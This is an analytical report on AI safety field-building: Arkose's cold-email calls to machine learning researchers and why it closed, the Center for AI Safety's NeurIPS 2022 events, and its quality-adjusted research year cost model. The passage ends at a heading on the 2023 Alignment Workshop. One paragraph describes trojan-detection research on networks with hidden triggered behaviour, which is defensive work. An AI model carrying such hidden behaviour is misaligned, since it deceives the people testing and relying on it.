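After Brook replaced Gates, the response rate to Arkose's cold emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7%, or from about one response per 34 emails to about one per 59.

Arkose gave two main reasons. It had contacted the most promising people first, so Brook was emailing those who had seemed less likely to be interested. She also worked in Britain, whereas Gates had been on the US west coast, so the many researchers in the United States could now book only morning calls.

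Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to tell apart because the caller changed at the same time. The time difference would matter most if Arkose counted only people who booked a call as responses, because inconvenient appointment times do not stop anyone from replying to an email. Gates's Stanford connection may also have helped, since recipients could quickly look up who had sent the email. If the ranking was the main cause, it had at least identified people who were more likely to reply.

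The pace of calls also fell. Arkose had held 161 by the summer of 2024, soon after the handover, or about 23 a month. *Operations Lead*, an Arkose job advertisement from that autumn, gives a total of 188, so Brook had started at around eight a month. She then reached about 15 a month, bringing the total to 311 by the following June.

A larger share of the later calls came from referrals and applications. Direct emails, which Arkose considered the most valuable part of its work, had produced 66% of calls when the total was 223, but only 58% by the end. If Arkose counted them the same way both times, direct emails produced only about 32 of the last 88 calls.

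Arkose also seems to have lost people between their response and the call. At a response rate of 2.3%, it would have needed about 7,800 emails to produce 179 calls if everyone who responded had one. But even 200 emails a week for eighteen months comes to about 15,600. Either Arkose sent emails in far fewer weeks than its description suggests, or at least half of those who responded never had a call. In the second case, Arkose sent roughly 90 to 220 emails for each call.

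Arkose looked for new leads and worked on its emails, its public image and Brook's working hours. It also considered running a stall or event at machine learning conferences, advertising through leading computer science departments, and adding a second caller in the United States. It had tried contacting cybersecurity professionals, and thought some astrophysicists might be suitable because they were used to machine learning and very large datasets.

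Arkose estimated that it could hold up to 800 calls a year with a dedicated caller, but finding enough people would have been difficult. If 60% of those calls had come from cold emails at a response rate of 1.7%, Arkose would have needed to send about 540 emails a week, even if everyone who responded took a call. That is more than it had sent in its busiest weeks, and it would have used up the list of authors faster.

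## Arkose: what the calls achieved and why it closed

Arkose closed in June 2025 because it could not raise the money for another year of calls. Most participants who gave feedback had said their call helped, and several funders had told Arkose that it came close to meeting their standard. None of the funders seems to have explained publicly why it fell short.

### What participants said after their calls

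After a first call, Arkose sent the participant a feedback form asking how much they thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety work. Arkose reported in its closing statement that 52% of participants had given feedback and that 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement. That is about 126 of the 311 people.

These percentages had hardly changed since the summer of 2024, when Arkose published a more detailed breakdown. By then it had held 161 calls, and 86 people had answered the question. The head counts below are calculated from Arkose's percentages.

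| Reported effect of the call | Share of answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 61.6% | 53 |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 13.9% | 12 |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% | 3 |
| None of these | 21% | 18 |

When Arkose had 115 answers, the most common was one to three months, which 42 people gave. Three people reported a significant change of trajectory but felt unable to express it in months. The count was already three after the first 86 answers, so apparently none of the next 29 people reported such a change.

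Nearly half the participants never filled in the form about their call. If the call accelerated none of them, the share of all participants it accelerated is about 41%, and if it accelerated all of them, the share is about 89%. The lower half of that range is more likely, because people who got little from a call have less reason to fill in the form. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to benefit as those who did, the share would be about 59%. Even the 41% figure assumes the replies were accurate.

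Acceleration is also easier for some participants to estimate than for others. Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist whose testimonial Arkose published, was already planning a career change into AI safety and left with a series of steps to take. Someone in that position can estimate how much time a call saved. A professor who had never heard of AI safety has no planned move to bring forward, so it is hard to know what an answer of "one to three months" would mean. The headline percentage combines both kinds of participant, although Arkose expected its greatest counterfactual effect among newcomers.

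The surveys were more useful for comparing callers. Of 38 people who gave feedback after a call with Victoria Brook, 76% reported an acceleration, compared with 79% for Vael Gates. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of about ten points, but a large drop in quality would probably have shown up. Brook got fewer responses to her emails than Gates had, but the people who talked to her seem to have found the calls about as useful.

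### Six months later

Arkose sent participants another short form six months after the call. By the time it had held 223 calls, it had received 12 replies. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done new research they would not otherwise have done. Some may have done both, so between five and eight of the 12 had done at least one of these.

These answers are better evidence than the acceleration figures, because respondents were reporting things they had already done and attributed to the call. But very few people responded. Arkose had probably held about 150 calls at least six months earlier. If it sent the form to all of those participants, fewer than one in ten replied. If none of the others did new research, about 2% of those participants did, compared with 25% of those who replied.

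Other evidence suggests that the people who replied were unusually active. Nearly everyone answered Gates's follow-up in 2022, and 15% reported taking new actions at work. Hobbhahn later reviewed a further year of conversations, mostly with lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society, and estimated that fewer than one in ten of these people had started spreading the message or meaningfully changed what they did.

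Arkose did give the reader who had asked about participants' later careers a chart of answers to the six-month form. These answers were also self-reported, so the chart could not replace a check of what participants had published. Arkose could have done that check without their help, since it knew their names and publication lists are public. At ten minutes each, looking up all 311 participants would have taken about 52 hours, and reporting only a total would not have identified anyone.

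Participants' favourable ratings of Arkose's introductions to experts are also a poor guide to the average call, because Arkose made introductions only where it saw a good fit.

### What a call cost

Arkose told donors that it needed about $25,000 a month and that each call cost about $1,000, including the website, the introductions and the follow-up. It calculated the cost per call by dividing a year's budget of $300,000 by the 300 calls it hoped to hold.

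Its actual spending was higher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a $683,000 grant for Arkose's general support, or about $2,200 for each of the 311 calls. Arkose may not have spent all of it. In May 2025 it said that $200,000, together with its remaining money, would pay for another year. If a year still cost $300,000, Arkose had about $100,000 left and had spent closer to $1,900 a call.

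Part of the gap arises because Arkose received the grant in mid-2023 and held its first calls in December, so the grant also paid for several months of preparation. The rest comes from the number of calls. At $25,000 a month, a cost of $1,000 per call requires 25 calls a month, which Arkose nearly managed under Gates. In Brook's first year it averaged about 13 a month, so each call cost about $1,900 even without start-up costs. The $1,000 figure was therefore a target for the coming year.

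Arkose spent little of its time talking to researchers. Its 311 calls averaged 37 minutes, or about 190 hours in total. In 2024 it advertised a salary of $75,000 to $95,000 for a second caller, which would be between a quarter and a third of its monthly budget. Most other costs would have been about the same for ten calls a month as for thirty, so the cost per call depended mainly on how many people accepted an invitation. Arkose said it could usefully spend at most $383,100 a year. With that budget and its maximum of 800 calls, each call would have cost less than $500, but Arkose was already struggling to find enough people.

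The table converts these figures into a cost per person who would say the call accelerated their involvement. The result depends on the cost of a call and on what one assumes about the people who gave no feedback.

| Assumption about people who gave no feedback | Share accelerated | At $1,000 a call | At $2,200 a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call accelerated none of them | 41% | $2,500 | $5,400 |
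| They benefited as often as those who answered | 78% | $1,300 | $2,800 |
| The call accelerated all of them | 89% | $1,100 | $2,500 |

Most accelerations were short. Counting 1.5 months for each person in the 2024 breakdown who reported up to three months, 7.5 for each who reported three to twelve, and zero for those who did not answer gives about 170 months from 161 calls, or roughly one month per call. The 12 people who reported three to twelve months account for more than half of that total. This estimate leaves out the three changes of trajectory, which could matter more than all the accelerations combined if they lasted.

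By this estimate, Arkose paid between $1,000 and $2,200 to bring someone's involvement forward by a month. Arkose called an acceleration of one to three months a great outcome for someone as senior as a professor. The price is reasonable if the person does a month of full-time safety research that would not otherwise have happened, because a month of an experienced researcher's salary costs considerably more. It is high if "involvement" means reading a few papers a month sooner. Arkose did not distinguish between the two in its question. The Center for AI Safety tried to address this problem by valuing its programmes in quality-adjusted research years, which weight research time by who does the work and what it is about.

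### How the money ran out

Arkose won its main grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, before it had any results to show. Six advisers took part in that funding round on behalf of the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Each adviser specified how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm then allocated funds on behalf of each adviser in turn. According to the fund, this generally favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over those that everyone is excited about. An unproven project can therefore do well with one enthusiastic supporter.

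Arkose expected the money to last until May or June 2025. It later received another $10,000 from the same fund as a speculation grant, which the fund pays before an allocation round is complete. No larger grant seems to have followed. Arkose also asked for at least $75,000 on Manifund, a website where donors can support projects directly. This would cover three months, which Arkose considered the minimum time needed to find more funding.

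On 8 May 2025 Arkose published an appeal saying it might have to close within weeks. It needed at least $200,000 and expected to hold between 300 and 800 more calls over the following year. Even 300 calls would have required nearly twice its recent pace. Arkose wrote that several funders had said it was close to meeting their bar, "but not quite there". It would take small donations only if they added up to enough to keep it going, and one person expressed interest in pledging $8,000 if the total came close to that amount.

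Arkose did not raise enough money, and in June it announced that it was closing. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. It had considered changing its work substantially to appeal to them, but it had little money left and had received "little to no feedback".

A general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reports that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Arkose was asking for about a thousandth of that. Transformer also describes a tight circle of donors with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Arkose did not name the funders who turned it down, but if they belonged to this circle, several of the refusals may have reflected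 much the same judgement.

### Possible reasons for the refusals

When a reader asked why funders had not been persuaded, Arkose suggested that they might have worried about putting senior researchers off AI safety. It called this "just a guess" and expected that several factors were involved. Some months earlier, it had told donors on Manifund about three ways the project could fail, but no funder is known to have given any of them as a reason.

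One possible explanation was that the model might fall short of funders' standards even if Arkose carried it out well. Arkose conceded that getting newcomers to act after a single call might be "just too hard to do", but said that its early evidence was encouraging and that it was looking for better ways to track long-term outcomes. To an outsider, the weak long-term evidence is the most convincing explanation for the refusals. A funder could see that people liked the calls but would have only a dozen replies about what they did next. However, Arkose offered donors private summaries of individual calls, so funders may have had more evidence.

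Another concern was that there might be too few suitable people. Arkose agreed that the population was small but said that it grew every year and that better leads would raise the response rate. The concern was serious because fewer calls made each one more expensive.

Arkose also considered that AI safety might not need more researchers, or might need only exceptionally talented ones. It acknowledged that many of the best jobs and grants were already very competitive, but argued that experienced machine learning researchers were better placed to compete for them than junior applicants. It also argued that outreach to senior people still made sense if talent was scarce at the top. If the field had enough researchers, Arkose might concentrate on academics, who could study large-scale risks with little support from AI safety organisations, though it admitted that this would be hard without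 dedicated funding.

This objection weakens some of the six-month results more than others. If hundreds of people apply for each job, five more applicants add little unless one of them is better than the person an employer would otherwise have hired. A professor who already has a salary can start a safety project without taking a job from another applicant. So if jobs are the bottleneck, the three people who did new research are stronger evidence of Arkose's value than the five who applied for jobs.

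### The risk of putting senior people off

Bad outreach may be worse than none. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes someone who berates an AI researcher for hastening the apocalypse and then invites them to change sides. The researcher refuses and becomes more likely to dismiss later approaches, even good ones, as an argument they have already rejected. The harm could last for years, and a professor can pass a low opinion of AI safety on to students and colleagues.

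David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An unsolicited email offering a conversation about human extinction could easily confirm that suspicion.

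Gates took the risk seriously before founding Arkose. *AI safety field building projects I'd like to see* had proposed an organisation that would search the literature for promising researchers and design outreach for them. In *Re: "Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers"*, Gates responded that most people would be a poor fit for the role, because experienced researchers have more complicated status hierarchies than outsiders can see, and warned people against trying it on their own initiative. Gates wanted anyone doing this work to have read, or have a plan to read, all the main texts of a technical AI safety course.

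Arkose's defence was that it worked carefully. It held calls with people who knew the technical literature, avoided rapid growth and said it would hire a second caller only if it was particularly excited about the person. It thought that few people had found their calls actively unhelpful. Its surveys can't show whether this was true, since annoyed participants were unlikely to return the form. The thousands of emails it sent were a separate risk, because recipients who found them presumptuous would have appeared in Arkose's records only as people who had not replied.

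Most of the academics Hobbhahn spoke to were more open to concerns about AI than he had expected, although they disliked alarmism. He advised explaining the problem without pressing people to agree, since someone who has heard a sensible account is less likely to think the field crazy the next time they come across it. On that view, a good call can help even if the person does nothing afterwards.

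The harm from putting someone off safety research depends on how likely they were to take it up without the call. Suppose that calls lead one professor in 50 to start safety research and put another one in 50 off it permanently. If the second professor had a 10% chance of taking up the subject later, the expected loss is a tenth of a researcher against a gain of one. Calls would have to put off ten times as many people as they won over for the losses to match the gains. At a 50% chance, twice as many would be enough, and any influence on students and colleagues would lower the threshold further.

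A sceptical professor is probably more likely now to come round without an outreach organisation's help, since Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Putting such a professor off therefore does more harm, and a successful call does less good, because more professors will hear the arguments from colleagues or students anyway. But a message about AI safety also looks less strange than it did, so a competent caller should put fewer people off.

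### After the closure

A reader of the closing statement thought that no other organisation was filling Arkose's niche. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* supports this impression. Its examples of field-building include fellowships, university groups, FAR.AI's workshops and 80,000 Hours' own career guidance, which serves experienced professionals as well as recent graduates. None is a programme that cold-emails machine learning researchers who have shown no interest in AI safety and offers them one-to-one calls. The list is a selection, so it could omit a small or unpublicised project.

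Some of Arkose's work continues elsewhere. Gates's new employer, FAR.AI, runs workshops that draw on some of the same researchers. Arkose expected its online resources to stay available but be updated less often, and a copy of its website is online under Brook's name. These resources mainly help people who are already looking for them.

Arkose still thought that "the right team" could succeed with direct outreach, and Brook offered to talk to anyone considering it. A new organisation would have to build its own list of contacts and find a caller professors would take seriously. To avoid Arkose's difficulty with funders, it would also need to record, from its first month, what participants went on to publish.

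## The Center for AI Safety's conference programmes and its estimate of their value

Arkose sent dozens of emails for every researcher who responded. Thousands of machine learning researchers already attend conferences, where an organiser can attract some of them with an event or a prize instead of writing to each one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried this at NeurIPS in 2022 with a workshop, a social and a competition. These were open events, so they test a less laborious alternative to private contact.

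In July 2023 the Center published an estimate of the value of such programmes. It rated the social, which cost about $5,200, as roughly 170 times more cost-effective than paying a scientist to do safety research. The Center also released the code behind the estimate, so outsiders could see how it reached that figure.

### What the Center offered researchers

NeurIPS lets independent organisers run workshops on particular subjects. Researchers submit papers, and those whose papers are accepted present their work to the other participants. The ML Safety Workshop took place online on 9 December 2022. According to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, its five organisers included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, and Jacob Steinhardt. It lasted seven hours and included six invited talks, two poster sessions and a panel discussion. Sam Bowman gave the last talk, "What's the deal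 with AI safety?".

The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The Center gave the second set of awards for explanations, included in an appendix to the paper, that engaged with existing arguments about such risks or with strategies for reducing them. The organisers wrote in their announcement that, to their knowledge, no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had emphasised and explicitly discussed existential risk.

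An author who wants the prize for an appendix has to look up the arguments about AI risk and apply them to their own work, which may take more thought than hearing them in a half-hour call. But the prize also rewards authors for describing research they have already done as safety research, which many of the academics Hobbhahn spoke to were willing to do without payment.

The organisers described the workshop differently to different audiences. Their announcement on a forum for people interested in effective altruism put existential risk first. The description on the conference's own page referred to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and did not mention existential risk. It listed four research areas: robustness (making systems reliable against adversaries and in unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and systemic safety (using machine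 learning to address wider risks, such as cyberattacks). A robustness researcher could therefore submit a paper without holding any view about human extinction.

The posters suggest this attracted a mixed group. Some were about safety in the Center's sense, such as a mathematical analysis of what goes wrong when a program uses a mistaken model of people to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Others were ordinary machine learning, such as a method for training image classifiers when some categories have few examples. Hobbhahn was an author of two posters, so at least some presenters already knew about AI risk.

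The social was a simpler event, which NeurIPS (2022) listed as a "semi-structured social meetup". The organisers, David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer, suggested topics such as interpretability, AI governance and concrete threat models, and encouraged people to arrange one-to-one meetings through the conference app. The listing did not mention the Center, but the Center later evaluated the social as one of its own programmes.

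The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition with about $50,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to work out whether a neural network contained a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as when an image contains a particular pattern. Detecting trojans matters for safety because a network that behaves well in every test could still behave badly once its trigger appears.

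Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center. The grant mainly funded a fellowship for philosophers, but it also supported prizes for safety-related competitions at NeurIPS 2022 and a workshop on adversarial robustness.

By December 2025 CAIS listed the workshop and the Trojan competition as past projects. Its active projects included a computing cluster, free for safety researchers, that can train and run large AI systems. It also ran SafeBench, a competition that offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new benchmarks (standard tests) that help assess and reduce the risks of AI. The cluster and the competition are most useful to researchers who already want to do safety work but lack the computing power or a professional incentive.

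The Center has also held closed events, such as a workshop on verification co-hosted with FAR.AI, but most of these programmes were open. An open event avoids the low response rate of cold outreach, but its organisers have little control over who attends. The social was listed as open to people "interested in or working on AI safety topics", so it probably drew many who were already sympathetic. A social can attract a roomful of people for the cost of a few calls, but it is unlikely to reach as large a share of newcomers as Arkose's cold emails did.

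### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center needed a common unit to compare a social event with a prize competition. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) introduced the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), modelled loosely on the quality-adjusted life year used in health economics.

One QARY is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community who works at peak productivity and stays in AI. The research must happen now rather than later, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to fool them.

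The Center's estimate weights research by who does it and by its topic. The Center considered an hour of a professor's work as valuable as ten hours of a scientist's, so a professor has a weight of 10. It considered research on trojans ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, so trojans also have a weight of 10. Topics with little bearing on safety have a weight close to zero.

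The QARYs that one participant produces over a career are:

QARYs per participant = T × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt

*t* is the number of years since the programme began, and the integral covers the 60 years from that point. *T* is the weight for the type of researcher and *A* is the weight for ability. *L* is the amount of research the person does, *R* is the relevance of the topic, *P* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *D* is the discount on later research and *S* is the chance that the person is still working in AI. The benefit of a programme is the number of extra QARYs its participants produce because of it. Cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

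The Center illustrated the formula with an imaginary programme that costs $100,000 and supports 100 researchers. Each has an ability and type weight of 1 and works at their peak for 60 years, with no discount. The researchers would otherwise do no relevant research, but the programme gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness throughout their career. It therefore produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per researcher, or 60 in total. Dividing by the cost of $0.1 million gives a cost-effectiveness of 600 QARYs per $1 million.

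The 1% chance is the only thing the programme changes. The result is proportional to that chance, so doubling it to 2% would double the result. The Center could choose any number for the example, but someone had to estimate the equivalent figure for the real events.

The Center acknowledged that QARYs do not count work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. They also leave out some of the benefits that outreach organisers hope for. For example, a professor who never works on safety but reviews safety papers more fairly after attending the workshop adds nothing to the total.

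### From the example to the real events

The modellers estimated the value of the real events by starting with the imaginary programme and replacing its assumptions one group at a time. The table shows the number of QARYs after each step, with QARYs per $1 million in brackets.

| Step | Social | Workshop | Trojan challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs and numbers of participants | 180 (34,000) | 340 (3,100) | 120 (1,800) |
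| Adding the type of researcher | 400 (77,000) | 710 (6,500) | 45 (690) |
| Adding the relevance of their research | 2,100 (394,000) | 5,200 (47,000) | 360 (5,500) |
| Adding productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 150 (29,000) | 360 (3,300) | 26 (390) |

At the first step each participant produces 0.6 QARYs, as in the example, and only the costs and the number of participants change. The social cost $5,200, the challenge $65,000 and the workshop $110,000, of which $100,000 was prize money. A reader who ran the published code found that it used averages of about 310 people for the social, 210 for the challenge and 590 for the workshop. Nobody seems to have counted the guests, and the modellers called their figures "very rough estimates" of how many people stayed at the social for more than five minutes or watched at least one complete presentation at the workshop.

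The second step weights professors at 10, scientists at 1, and engineers and doctoral students at 0.1. Doctoral students' average weight rises to about 0.67 after they graduate, because some of them become scientists or professors. This step more than doubles the estimated benefit of the social and the workshop and cuts that of the challenge by more than 60%, because far more of the challenge's contestants were engineers.

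The results depend heavily on the weight for professors. The average guest at the social had a weight of about 2.2 (400 divided by 180). Since only professors have a weight above 1, they must account for at least 60% of the social's benefit at this step. If the Center had given them the same weight as scientists, the benefit would have been less than half as large. A higher weight for professors is reasonable because a professor directs a group of students, but some of those students may have been at the same event, where the Center counted them separately.

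The third step concerns what people work on. The modellers believed that half of the contestants' research in the Trojan challenge was already on trojans, with a weight of 10, and that the other half was on topics with a weight of 0.1, which gives an average relevance of 5.05. This excludes engineers, whom the modellers did not expect to change direction. They assumed that the challenge would shift 2% of the other half towards trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. The formula gives the same result whether everyone changed direction very slightly or a few people changed completely.

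The reader who ran the code found that the average guest's relevance rose from 0.206 to 0.2574 for the social. The workshop's effect was somewhat larger. Both shifts were between 0.05 and 0.1, compared with only 0.01 for the imaginary programme, which explains why the benefits grow so much at this step.

The last step reduces all three estimates by a factor of about 14, mostly because of discounting. The modellers assumed that research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, so research ten years from now is worth about a tenth as much. They reasoned that new areas of machine learning tend to grow exponentially at first, and that joining a field of three people matters more than joining a field of 300. They suggested that if interpretability research that reverse-engineers neural networks had begun a year earlier, the field might have had 20% more researchers by 2023, and they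 thought 30% was also plausible. They also acknowledged that later research could be worth more if the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems and better concepts.

After this step, a 60-year career is worth about 4.3 years of research at today's value. Multiplying 310 guests by an average weight of 2.2, a shift in relevance of 0.0514 and 4.3 effective years gives about 150 QARYs for the social. The number of guests is a rough estimate, and the other three numbers depend on the Center's judgement.

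### Why the events beat paying a scientist

The Center compared its events with funding research directly, such as paying a scientist $500,000 for a year of work on trojans or a doctoral student $250,000 for five years. It also considered two hypothetical events. One was the same workshop with $75,000 less prize money, and the other was a prize similar to the Trojan challenge but for work on power aversion, which means preventing AI systems from seeking power.

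| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power-aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

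Most of the gap comes from cost per person, which the Center estimated at about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge. To be generous to direct funding in other respects, the modellers assumed that the scientist and the student had ten times the average ability and would otherwise have done research irrelevant to safety.

A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the Center's companion analysis, could not find the tenfold ability multiplier in the published parameter files, where every ability setting appeared to be one. The scientist's result does seem to include the multiplier, since ten for ability times ten for trojans gives 100 QARYs for one year's work, and discounting and productivity could plausibly reduce that to 84.

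The comparison favours the events in another respect, because the modellers assumed that the benefit of funding a scientist stops when the money does, but that an event changes its participants' research for the rest of their careers. A scientist who spends a year on trojans would probably be more likely to keep doing such research than someone who had been to a party about AI safety. If the scientist had about a one in three chance of staying with the subject, direct funding would be as cost-effective as the Trojan challenge, but still far less cost-effective than the social.

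Even if its true effect were 100 times smaller than estimated, the social would produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, still more than funding the scientist. The same error would put the workshop at 33, slightly below the doctoral student. The case for holding a cheap social therefore holds even if the model is far off, while the case for a workshop with $100,000 in prizes depends much more on the model's details.

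For a large budget, the Center's modellers recommended running several kinds of programme at once rather than only socials. A social cannot use much money, and a second one at the same conference would attract many of the same people.

The hypothetical events are useful for deciding how to spend money on prizes. Cutting the workshop's prize fund from $100,000 to $25,000 would lose only 110 of its 360 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore added about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The power-aversion prize does much better than the Trojan challenge because the Center gave power aversion a relevance of 100, ten times that of trojans. Someone who considered power-seeking less important could reverse the ranking while accepting all the facts about the two events.

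By the model's arithmetic, a professor who switched entirely from irrelevant research to trojans would be worth about 430 QARYs (10 × 10 × 4.3). An Arkose call costs roughly $2,000, so less than one chance in a thousand of causing such a switch would make it as cost-effective as funding the scientist. To match the social, the call would need a chance of about one in seven. The first seems easy to achieve and the second very difficult, though most of the people Arkose called were not professors.

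The Center's estimates for four student programmes ranged from 4.7 to 340 QARYs per $1 million, so the best of them came just below the Trojan challenge. This seems to conflict with Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, in which student groups did well. Discounting explains much of the difference. If an undergraduate will finish a doctorate in eight years, the Center values the research they do then at only a sixth of what it would be worth today. The modellers said that the choice between students and professionals could depend on this assumption. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a research year eight years from now would be worth more than four today.

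### Half a research year for each guest

The social's 150 QARYs come to nearly half a QARY for each of its 310 guests. On the Center's scale, a guest who stayed for six minutes did as much for AI safety, on average, as a scientist would by working on adversarial robustness for six months. The reader who ran the code found this surprising and wondered whether the Center knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had started there.

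The code started with a total gain in relevance of 20.6 points for the event and divided it among 400 guests. That total is equivalent to two guests giving up irrelevant research to work on trojans for the rest of their careers, or to a one in five chance that a single guest takes up a topic with a relevance of 100. The assumption is less absurd as a total, since a few people do change research direction after meeting the right collaborator.

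The estimate still looks optimistic beside the results of Gates's interviews, which lasted far longer than a few minutes at a party but led few people to report new actions at work. The social's guests were probably more sympathetic than Gates's interviewees, and so perhaps more likely to act, but a guest who was already interested in AI safety might well have found the same topic or collaborator at another event.

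The modellers also assumed that the effect lasts. If a guest's new interest faded by half every year, the social would produce about a quarter as many QARYs, which is still around 7,000 per $1 million.

A reader noticed that the code divided the total gain by 400 guests but then multiplied by an average of 312. If this was a mistake, correcting it would raise the estimated benefit to about 190 QARYs, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the gain.

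The social's cost is also uncertain. The model fixes the total budget at about $5,250, with roughly half going on preparation, so higher labour costs could leave no money for guests. In reality the Center would have spent more. If preparation had cost $6,400 instead of $2,700, the social would have cost about $9,000 and still produced nearly 17,000 QARYs per $1 million.

The model cannot produce a negative result, because the modellers gave each kind of participant either a small shift towards safety research or none. But a crowded social with a few overconfident enthusiasts might put a visiting professor off, and the professor's weight of 10 would then count against the event. On the Center's scale, one professor who abandoned trojans research because of a bad conversation would cancel out more than the social's entire estimated gain.

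### Who supplied the guesses

Most of the argument about the model concerned the shifts in relevance. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, said that the estimates for the social and the workshop seemed to rely heavily on how many people the events had "converted". He could not find an explanation of these numbers and asked how they were calculated.

Oliver Zhang, who had given the modellers high-level guidance, replied for the Center. The modellers had asked practitioners with direct experience of the programmes what they believed participants worked on before and afterwards, then multiplied the share for each topic by the Center's own judgement of its relevance. Zhang called the process far from perfect and said the Center would want to survey participants in future. He said it was very open to the possibility that better methods would give different answers.

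Zhang also argued that the ranking of the three programmes did not depend much on conversions. The assumed effect on each participant's research differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average weight of participants by a factor of about seven.

Filan was not persuaded, because he still did not know where the practitioners' numbers came from or why they believed them. He thought the numbers might be fine for an organisation that wanted to turn its own intuitions into decisions, but they were not obviously useful to anyone else. He also pointed out that the ranking would change if workshops produced 100 times as many conversions as socials, and that a factor of two was not obvious in advance.

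Filan's point about the ranking is strong. Zhang was right that the programmes' order follows from their costs and participants if their effects are similar, but that similarity was the practitioners' guess. The social is estimated to be about nine times as cost-effective as the workshop, so the two would tie if the practitioners had underestimated the workshop's effect on each participant, relative to the social's, by a factor of nine. Someone who spent days writing an analysis of existential risk for a prize could easily be nine times as likely to change direction as someone who chatted at the social. But most of the workshop's participants only watched, so the average difference would be smaller.

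*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* does not name the practitioners who helped with its assumptions or give their number. If they helped to run the events, they had seen the participants first-hand but also had a reason to think well of the results. Readers therefore cannot tell how much weight their guesses deserve.

The modellers described their assumptions as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". They said most came second-hand after brief thought, and that staff then adjusted them for consistency. They calculated that two reasonable views about the relevance of research topics could lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. With that much uncertainty, the model is better for showing which guesses matter than for measuring what the events achieved. The Center said it should support decisions rather than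 determine them.

### What a proper evaluation could find

The modellers also wrote that future assessments should replace the guesses by comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. The Center does not seem to have published such a comparison for its 2022 events.

The workshop would be the easiest to study because, unlike private calls, it left a public record. NeurIPS lists the poster authors by name, and their later papers are public. An outsider could compare them with authors who had similar publication records and presented at other workshops that year. The Center could make a better comparison with authors whose papers it narrowly rejected, since they had shown the same interest in the subject. To study the social, the Center would need a guest list, which may not exist.

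At a discount rate of 20% a year, half the benefit of an event held in December 2022 should have arrived by about January 2026.

A study like this would probably be too small to confirm the Center's estimate, for the same reason that a randomised trial of cold emails would be. If 20 people in each of two groups of 400 would have taken up a relevant topic anyway, chance would typically make the totals differ by about six. The Center's assumptions for the social imply a gain equivalent to only two people moving to trojans. The study could still detect an effect ten times larger, or rule one out. The social could therefore be worth far more than it cost without anyone being able to prove it.

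A group that works more intensively with fewer people has a better chance of measuring its effect. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research surveyed participants and tracked what they did after the camp, a short programme that introduces newcomers to safety research. It estimated that 5–10% plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

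On the Center's scale, a new researcher of average ability who spent a whole career on adversarial robustness would be worth about 4.3 QARYs, so the camp would produce 140 to 360 QARYs per $1 million. If all the new researchers worked on trojans instead, it would produce 1,400 to 3,600, close to the Center's estimate for its workshop. Arb's figures also involve judgement, since no survey can show directly who would have joined the field without the camp, but its assessors could at least start with people whose careers they had followed.

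## The first Alignment Workshop, San Francisco, February 2023

On 27 and 28 February 2023, 80 people met in San Francisco for talks and debate about alignment. The organisers chose each guest individually, whereas almost anyone at NeurIPS could join the social that a different group, the Center for AI Safety, had held less than three months earlier. FAR.AI, which later took over the workshop series, describes the guests in *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023) as some of the world's leading machine learning researchers.

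The organisers worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced speakers, kept time and later published the recordings. One speaker mentioned that the group was "at OpenAI", so the company seems to have provided the venue. An invitation from these hosts was much harder to ignore than a cold email from Arkose, because even a professor with no interest in alignment might want to spend two days with the people building the most capable language models.

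### Why the two fields had not talked

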